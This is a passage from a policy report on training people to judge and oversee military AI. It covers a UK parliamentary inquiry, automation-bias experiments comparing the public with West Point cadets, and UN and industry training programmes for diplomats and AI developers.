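The British Parliament has looked at the same shortage more systematically. In December 2023 the House of Commons Defence Committee began an inquiry into whether the country had the people, industry and infrastructure for military AI. In March 2024 a subcommittee questioned James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, along with a senior official and a general (House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024). Cartlidge's government lost an election that July, and the Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* in January 2025.

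The committee found "pockets of excellence" in the Ministry of Defence but thought the ministry still treated AI as a "novelty or a niche interest", Computer Weekly reported. It wanted the ministry to map what it would need to run AI, including computing power, secure cloud services, data centres, chips and frontier models, and to judge whether the supply was adequate and could withstand disruption. A ministry needs several of the same things to test a model independently, so officials could also use the map to see which suppliers' claims they would be able to check themselves.

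Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the subcommittee, was more concerned with speed. She said AI's use in Ukraine had shown its military advantage and that Britain "must move fast to avoid falling behind", according to WiredGov's *Defence Committee* (2025). A House of Lords committee had advised the government in December 2023 to "proceed with caution". The Lords were examining autonomous weapons, while the Commons committee was examining the whole of defence. The two recommendations therefore conflict less than they appear to, since a ministry can move quickly on software that sorts invoices while taking more time over targeting.

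The government's reply came out on 4 April 2025 (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, 2025). Two months later the government published its Strategic Defence Review, which proposed a "Digital Warfighter" group of technical specialists to deploy alongside other troops. Ministers accepted all the review's recommendations. Like War Force, the group would put engineers close to the fighting, but it would not by itself give the ministry more people to examine what it buys. Britain has hired such people at the AI Security Institute, but they work for the science department.

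### How knowledge of AI changes reliance on it

All this training is based on the assumption that people who know more about AI will use it with better judgement. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel for this reason. These countries worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries killed three people, partly because an automated aid made an error and crews normally left the system on its automatic settings.

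Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge affects reliance on automation by surveying about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. In the experiment, participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

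After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more, with only seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds the participant gave an answer, received advice supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

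Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining a two-question quiz, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and their experience of programming or using it. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

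The researchers explain the hump with what psychologists call the "beginner's bubble". People who know nothing about a technology tend to distrust it. After a few good experiences they feel they understand it, but they have not seen it fail often enough to know its limits, so their confidence grows faster than their skill. With more experience, they learn when to check. The hump was steepest for familiarity, the part of the score based on hearing and reading about AI, where reliance rose from 19 to 29 per cent before falling to 22.

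The result should worry anyone planning a short course for millions of people, because such a course could take many of them from no knowledge of AI to a little. But the experiment can't show that a course would have this result, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. A course focused on AI's mistakes might have a very different effect from years of reading positive news about it.

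The curve calls for caution. The three percentages measure reliance, not over-reliance, because some of the advice was right and changing an answer was not always an error. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, and three-quarters of the responses came from people below about 0.31 on an index that ran to 0.86. The statistical model allowed the line only one bend, although a plain plot of the averages has a similar hump. Other results make the researchers' explanation more plausible. Among people who had done badly when practising, and so had reason to doubt themselves, the share of correct decisions about AI advice rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 as their background in AI increased.

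Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. For the invented ministry's launcher-spotting software, this would be a reason to keep training officers to recognise launchers in drone video without its help. Once the software does that work every day, their own skill will fade, and they'll be less able to tell when a suggestion is wrong.

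### Cadets and the public

A later experiment used future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. For the main comparison they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful participant could see the right answer:

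| Outcome | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 9.0% of trials | 3.9% of trials |
| Rejected right AI advice | 45.1% of trials | 44.4% of trials |

The cadets made less than half as many errors of over-reliance as the public. The estimated error rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public when the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and allowed for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

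The experiment can't separate the effect of West Point's teaching, which includes AI for all cadets, from other causes. West Point selects its students carefully. All the cadets in the experiment were American, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in 2025, when far more people had used AI than in 2022, the year of the first survey. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it. Kahn and her colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

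Once the researchers had allowed for whether someone was a cadet, a person's background in AI did not significantly predict over-reliance, which counts against the simplest argument for AI courses. Their model looked only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall, like the one found earlier. How cadets learn to make decisions under pressure may protect them more than what they know about algorithms.

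The cadets were no better than the public at accepting good advice, and rejecting good advice can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes disregarded correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, as Kahn and colleagues recount. A course that taught officers only to distrust software might keep them from following bad advice but lead them to reject good advice more often.

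The experiment did not test a third kind of error, which is overlooking an aircraft because the AI didn't flag it. The researchers showed every aircraft to every participant, so this couldn't happen. An officer with a list of suspected launchers faces this problem all the time, because the 5 per cent that the software misses aren't on the list.

The cadets' response to information about testing may be the most useful finding for a defence ministry. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly tested, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference among the public. Officers can apparently adjust their trust to the evidence for a system, but somebody has to give them that evidence. The researchers gave it to the cadets in one reliable sentence, but in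 practice it may be in the supplier's files.

### Using AI and questioning it

The American schemes mostly teach people to use AI or pay people to build it. GenAI.mil training teaches an officer how to write a request, and a War Force engineer connects a model to the unit's data. Judging whether a system works well takes other skills, such as working out how many names on a list are likely to be wrong, designing a fair trial, and noticing that a supplier has measured accuracy over the wrong terrain. The Army's 49B officers may learn these skills, and the Pennsylvania course covered them briefly.

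Buyers also need to know how to turn such questions into contract terms before anyone signs. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, once planned to teach data analysis and AI to more than 3,000 people, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Defense Personnel to Undergo Data, AI Upskilling Under Pentagon Initiative*. That is the right group to train, but it is small compared with the 1.5 million users of GenAI.mil, and general data skills are only a start. A contracting officer would learn more from comparing two real contracts for similar software, only one of which gave the military test results by terrain. GAO has already recommended collecting such lessons.

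Teaching people to use AI still has some value for oversight. Someone who has seen a model make up a regulation will believe that it can also report a target that isn't there, and a department where nobody had used AI would struggle to write sensible rules for it. But everyday paperwork gives a misleading idea of how often a model fails in war. A clerk sees most mistakes quickly because incorrect forms are returned, while an officer who approves a strike on a wrongly identified vehicle may never find out, and so can't learn from the mistake without training that gives the right answers afterwards.

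An army could build such training from its own recordings. An instructor would show officers 293 flagged vehicles, of which 95 were launchers, let them decide which to strike, and then show them what each one was. Some sets would include vehicles recorded in low sun or flagged by a new version of the software. The exercise would give officers practice and teach them how the system fails and how rare launchers are. The instructor could count wrong strikes and missed launchers separately.

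The Pentagon could also find out cheaply whether its current courses improve judgement. The courses have more applicants than places, so it could fill the next places by lottery and then give the same test, which includes both right and wrong AI advice, to those who had taken the course and those still waiting. A few hundred people would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the public.

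## Awareness programmes for diplomats and AI developers

The United Nations and its partners offer voluntary training to diplomats and private engineers, since the UN can't order them to take a course the way an army can order its officers. Diplomats mostly need to learn how AI systems work and fail. Engineers know much of that already, but few have studied the law of war or considered how an army might use what they build.

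### What the two groups misunderstand

In May 2026 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held a webinar on words that engineers and policymakers use differently. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026) summarises the discussion. In AI research, "accuracy" means the percentage of correct answers on one set of test data. Diplomats negotiating about autonomous weapons care more about "predictability", the ability to foresee how a weapon will behave wherever an army expects to use it. One panellist feared that policymakers who confuse the two will base rules on a figure that nobody can confirm in combat.

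The panel also discussed how companies and policymakers can each leave complying with the law to the other. Companies attach caveats to their test results that make the army responsible for how it uses the system, while policymakers may assume that engineers have already designed the system to comply. Experts on the panel added that suppliers have no obligation to consider international humanitarian law in their evaluations.

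An engineer who doesn't know the law can choose the wrong measure in good faith. In the area with 10,000 vehicles and 100 launchers, the invented ministry's software classified 98 per cent of vehicles correctly. A program that flagged nothing would score 99 per cent, because it would be right about the 9,900 vehicles that aren't launchers. A military lawyer couldn't work out from either score how many civilian vehicles would end up on the list.

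The law can also affect a system's design. Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. If a program labels everyone as either a fighter or a civilian, an officer using it can't see which cases were doubtful. An engineer who knew the rule could add a third label, "unsure", before the army trained anyone on the software.

### A week in Geneva

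UNIDIR's Women in AI Fellowship is a week-long course in Geneva for diplomats. According to UNIDIR, only one in three diplomats accredited to arms control and disarmament forums is a woman, and it set up the course partly to change that. The course took 31 fellows in 2024 and 33 in each of the next two years.

The fellows learn how AI works, where its biases come from, how armed forces use it and how international humanitarian law applies. In the first year, they also visited AI researchers at a technical university in Lausanne (UNIDIR, 2024). The 2026 course included exercises on governing military AI, a Netflix documentary about "killer robots" and a trip to the physics laboratory CERN (UNIDIR, 2026). It ended three days before the UN's June exchange on military AI, so fellows who attended the exchange could immediately use what they had learned.

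Far more people apply than UNIDIR can take. It had 102 applicants in 2024, 262 in 2025 and more than 200, from 100 countries, in 2026. UNIDIR credited only governments with funding the first two courses, and twelve governments and Microsoft with funding the third. Only some fellows get help with their costs, which makes it harder for the ministries that can least afford it to send people to Geneva.

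Diplomats may not need an engineer's knowledge, which a week-long course is too short to teach. *Benchmark I*, by Afina and Mannsperger, reports the views of Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry, who spoke at a UNIDIR conference in March 2025. He thought that capacity-building should mainly serve policymakers, commanders and diplomats, and that specialists should make their knowledge usable for them. He also criticised courses that teach only the risks of AI, because states have to weigh the benefits too.

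At the same conference, a Dutch defence official gave the example of the Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun, which shoots down incoming missiles and has operated with little human help for almost 25 years. It runs on an optimisation algorithm that the Dutch do not count as AI and consider more reliable than AI for the job. A buyer who knows this can ask whether a product needs AI at all, and a treaty negotiator can see that a ban on "AI weapons" might not cover the Goalkeeper.

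### Templates and webinars

For ministries that cannot send anyone, UNIDIR also offers its AI Policy Portal, an online tool for sharing information about states' policies, and draft guidelines for writing a national strategy on AI in security and defence (UNIDIR, 2026). Some states in its regional consultations had no national policy on military AI, so the guidelines would at least give their officials a place to start. But a ministry might copy a promise of legal review into its strategy without having anyone to carry out the reviews.

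South Korea funds UNODA's webinars, the Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues, which are cheaper to attend than a course. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* reports 205 people at the first webinar and 187 at the second, about half of them from member states. Another 33 delegates met in person in July 2025. The 2026 webinar on vocabulary drew more than 160 participants.

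The second webinar dealt with capacity-building. According to UNODA's *Second MAPS Dialogue on Capacity Building and International Cooperation on AI* (2025), Major Jamal Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry stressed the need to train and retain staff. Valeria Chiappini Koscina described Chile's difficulty in getting its ministries to work together on AI. Sumaya Nur Adan, speaking for civil society, asked for shared computing power and tools for evaluating models. She also recommended "model cards", documents in which civilian developers state a model's purpose and risks. Officials who learn about model cards at a webinar can immediately ask suppliers for them, but they need more than a webinar to obtain computing power or retain trained staff.

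### Teaching the developers

UNODA ran the largest programme for developers for three years with SIPRI, the Stockholm institute. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) set aside about €1.78 million for it. Vincent Boulanin, who led the work at SIPRI, called AI developers "a first line of defence" because they understand the technology best.

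The programme held five two-day workshops for master's and doctoral students. Eighteen students from 13 countries went to Tallinn in February 2024, and 18 from 11 countries went to Lisbon that June, according to UNODA's *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025). They practised "red-teaming and blue-teaming", in which one side looks for ways to misuse a technology and the other tries to prevent that misuse. The organisers offered to pay for students' travel when they advertised the Brussels workshop. If the other three workshops were about the same size as those in Tallinn and Lisbon, the programme taught roughly 90 students. UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) could reach many more, because lecturers can use it in their own courses.

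*Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) also drew on six closed-door meetings with companies. Participants in the project included Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Anthropic and the robot maker Boston Dynamics. The companies described how they look for misuse and try to stop it. Boston Dynamics, for example, had developed ways to detect when someone has armed one of its robot dogs. Smaller firms said they could not afford full risk assessments and asked for checklists and simple ways to screen customers.

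Boulanin and colleagues found that students and small firms had only a "superficial and uneven" understanding of how AI can endanger peace. This was their impression from what they heard at their own events, and they did not measure it. They blamed teaching that rarely covers the subject and academic careers that reward publication but not caution. Many large universities have boards that can warn researchers about misuse, but usually only if the researchers consult them, which junior researchers often don't do.

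The programme's aim only partly fits military AI. The EU wanted developers to keep civilian technology from "irresponsible actors", such as terrorists who convert hobby drones. By 2025, as Boulanin and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Meta were no longer reluctant to take military contracts. Their engineers now also have to think about legitimate customers who use the product as agreed, so they need to know what a military lawyer will ask about the system.

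Some engineers on Microsoft's work for Unit 8200 reportedly knew that the data would include raw intelligence, so ignorance was not the main problem there either. A course on the law of war might have helped them recognise a problem, but they would also have needed a manager who wanted to hear about it.

### Microsoft's roundtable and the industry framework

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. According to UNIDIR, most people at the first meeting came from industry and research, with a few government representatives. Participants chose six priorities, including capacity-building, data practices and managing systems throughout their working lives, and UNIDIR organised its 2025 conference mainly around these. The roundtable brings together people who seldom meet. The Internet Governance Forum's *Responsible AI in Security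 Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) lists Microsoft, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Kenya's defence ministry and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences as partners in one workshop.

UNIDIR wants companies to accept some responsibilities as well as take part in discussions. With the UN human rights office, it is writing a framework of voluntary guidelines on how firms should design, test and support military AI. UNIDIR (2026) announced the framework's "launch" at the REAIM summit in February, but this was mainly the start of drafting. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* still calls the guidelines "proposed" and invites companies to help write them.

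The named contributors to the guidelines are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Others have asked UNIDIR not to list them, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Palantir is involved. Contributors don't have to endorse the guidelines or promise to follow them, so a company can help to write them, argue for weaker wording and then ignore them.

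Voluntary guidelines could still help a ministry that is buying military AI. The ministry could copy a specific sentence from them, such as one on reporting false alarms, into its contract, making it binding. If a company had helped to draft that sentence but refused to accept it in a contract, the ministry could ask why.

### Evidence of results

The published evidence shows that people attend these events and like them. UNIDIR reports "overwhelmingly positive feedback" from the 2026 fellows, and its *Working towards more representative, more effective AI governance* (2025) reports that the 2025 fellows said the course addressed real gaps in their knowledge. This feedback is useful to future applicants, but it doesn't show whether participants can use what they learned.

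The EU planned to collect better evidence. The European External Action Service's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022) promised surveys before and after the programme's activities to show their short- and long-term value. UNODA and SIPRI also had to send quarterly reports, on which EU governments would base their evaluation. But UNODA's public accounts of the Tallinn and Lisbon workshops give only the number of students, their countries and what they did, with no survey results.

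A better test would look at what people can do afterwards:

| Programme | Evidence published | A more useful measure |
|---|---|---|
| Women in AI Fellowship | Fellows, applicants and feedback | Can a fellow find the missing figure in a supplier's brochure six months later? |
| UNODA webinars | Attendance | Do delegations define terms such as "accuracy" more consistently in their proposals? |
| Draft guidelines for national strategies | The guidelines themselves | Has a state that used them named a legal reviewer and completed a review? |
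| Student workshops | Number of students and their countries | Do former students consult a review board before publishing risky work? |
| Industry framework | Names of some contributors | Do signed contracts contain its terms? |

UNIDIR has enough applicants to draw up a shortlist, choose its fellows from it by lottery, and later test everyone on the list. The Pentagon could do the same with its own courses. With 33 fellows and 33 shortlisted applicants who missed out, the test would reliably detect only a large effect, one that put the average fellow ahead of about three-quarters of those not chosen. By combining three years of results, UNIDIR could detect an effect that put the average fellow ahead of about two-thirds of them.

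Contracts and legal reviews matter more than test scores, but changes in them are harder to attribute to a course. Diplomats seldom buy weapons, and a state that sends someone to a course in Geneva probably takes military AI more seriously than one that doesn't, so it might have written better contracts anyway. Contracts and legal reviews work better as measures of training for procurement officers and military lawyers, who do that work themselves. The NPSGlobal Foundation's *Executive Summary* of Argüello's proposals emphasises practical work of this kind.

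### Who pays and who chooses the lessons

Microsoft, which sells to armed forces, helps pay for the fellowship that teaches officials, supports the roundtable where they meet industry, and contributes to the guidelines for suppliers like itself. Boulanin and colleagues report that the largest AI companies generally prefer voluntary commitments to binding rules, and light national regulation to regulation through the UN. Diplomats who take these courses may later have to vote on those choices.

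A sponsor can influence a course without asking for anything. Organisers who hope for another grant may decide against a session on how to leave a cloud provider, and participants would not notice that it was missing. Funding from elsewhere can have a similar effect. Boulanin and colleagues cite an estimate that philanthropic funders put $110 million to $130 million into research on catastrophic AI risks in 2024. Critics say this money drew researchers away from more immediate harms, such as biased algorithms.

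Microsoft sells cloud services to armies, but there is some evidence that its support has not silenced criticism. At the 2025 conference that grew out of the roundtable, the Dutch official warned that a defence ministry loses control when technology companies own its critical infrastructure. UN human rights staff spoke there about the responsibilities of businesses as well as states.

UNIDIR replies to the objection that it can't write useful guidelines without industry. Teaching diplomats requires industry for much the same reason, since only the companies know how they test their newest models, what they record and which information they could give a buyer. Diplomats taught entirely by people outside the companies might ask for documents that don't exist.

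This is a good argument for including company engineers in the course, but they can take part without their employer paying for it. Governments could afford to pay instead. The EU's three-year programme cost less than €600,000 a year, and twelve governments already support the fellowship. Governments that pay have their own interests too. South Korea, for example, pays for UNODA's webinars, and it also exports arms and sponsors UN resolutions on military AI. If several governments paid, each would have less influence over the lessons.

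Independent experts can also do some of the teaching. UNODA's panel in May 2026 included Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has argued for keeping commercial foundation models out of military systems. According to Richard, some panellists wanted governments to slow their purchases because a "fabricated urgency" was leading them to cut tests short. Several objected that companies increasingly lead the discussion of how to check their own products.

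Ng wanted states to judge AI from knowledge they had developed themselves, without relying on "externally supplied conclusions". The United Arab Emirates tries to do this by building technology jointly with foreign partners. It developed its first remote-sensing satellites with South Korean partners, and the two sides shared the intellectual property. Few states can afford to learn that way, but a week-long course could use some of the same method. An independent engineer could give diplomats a real test report and let them work out for themselves what was missing from it, with a company's engineer there to answer questions.
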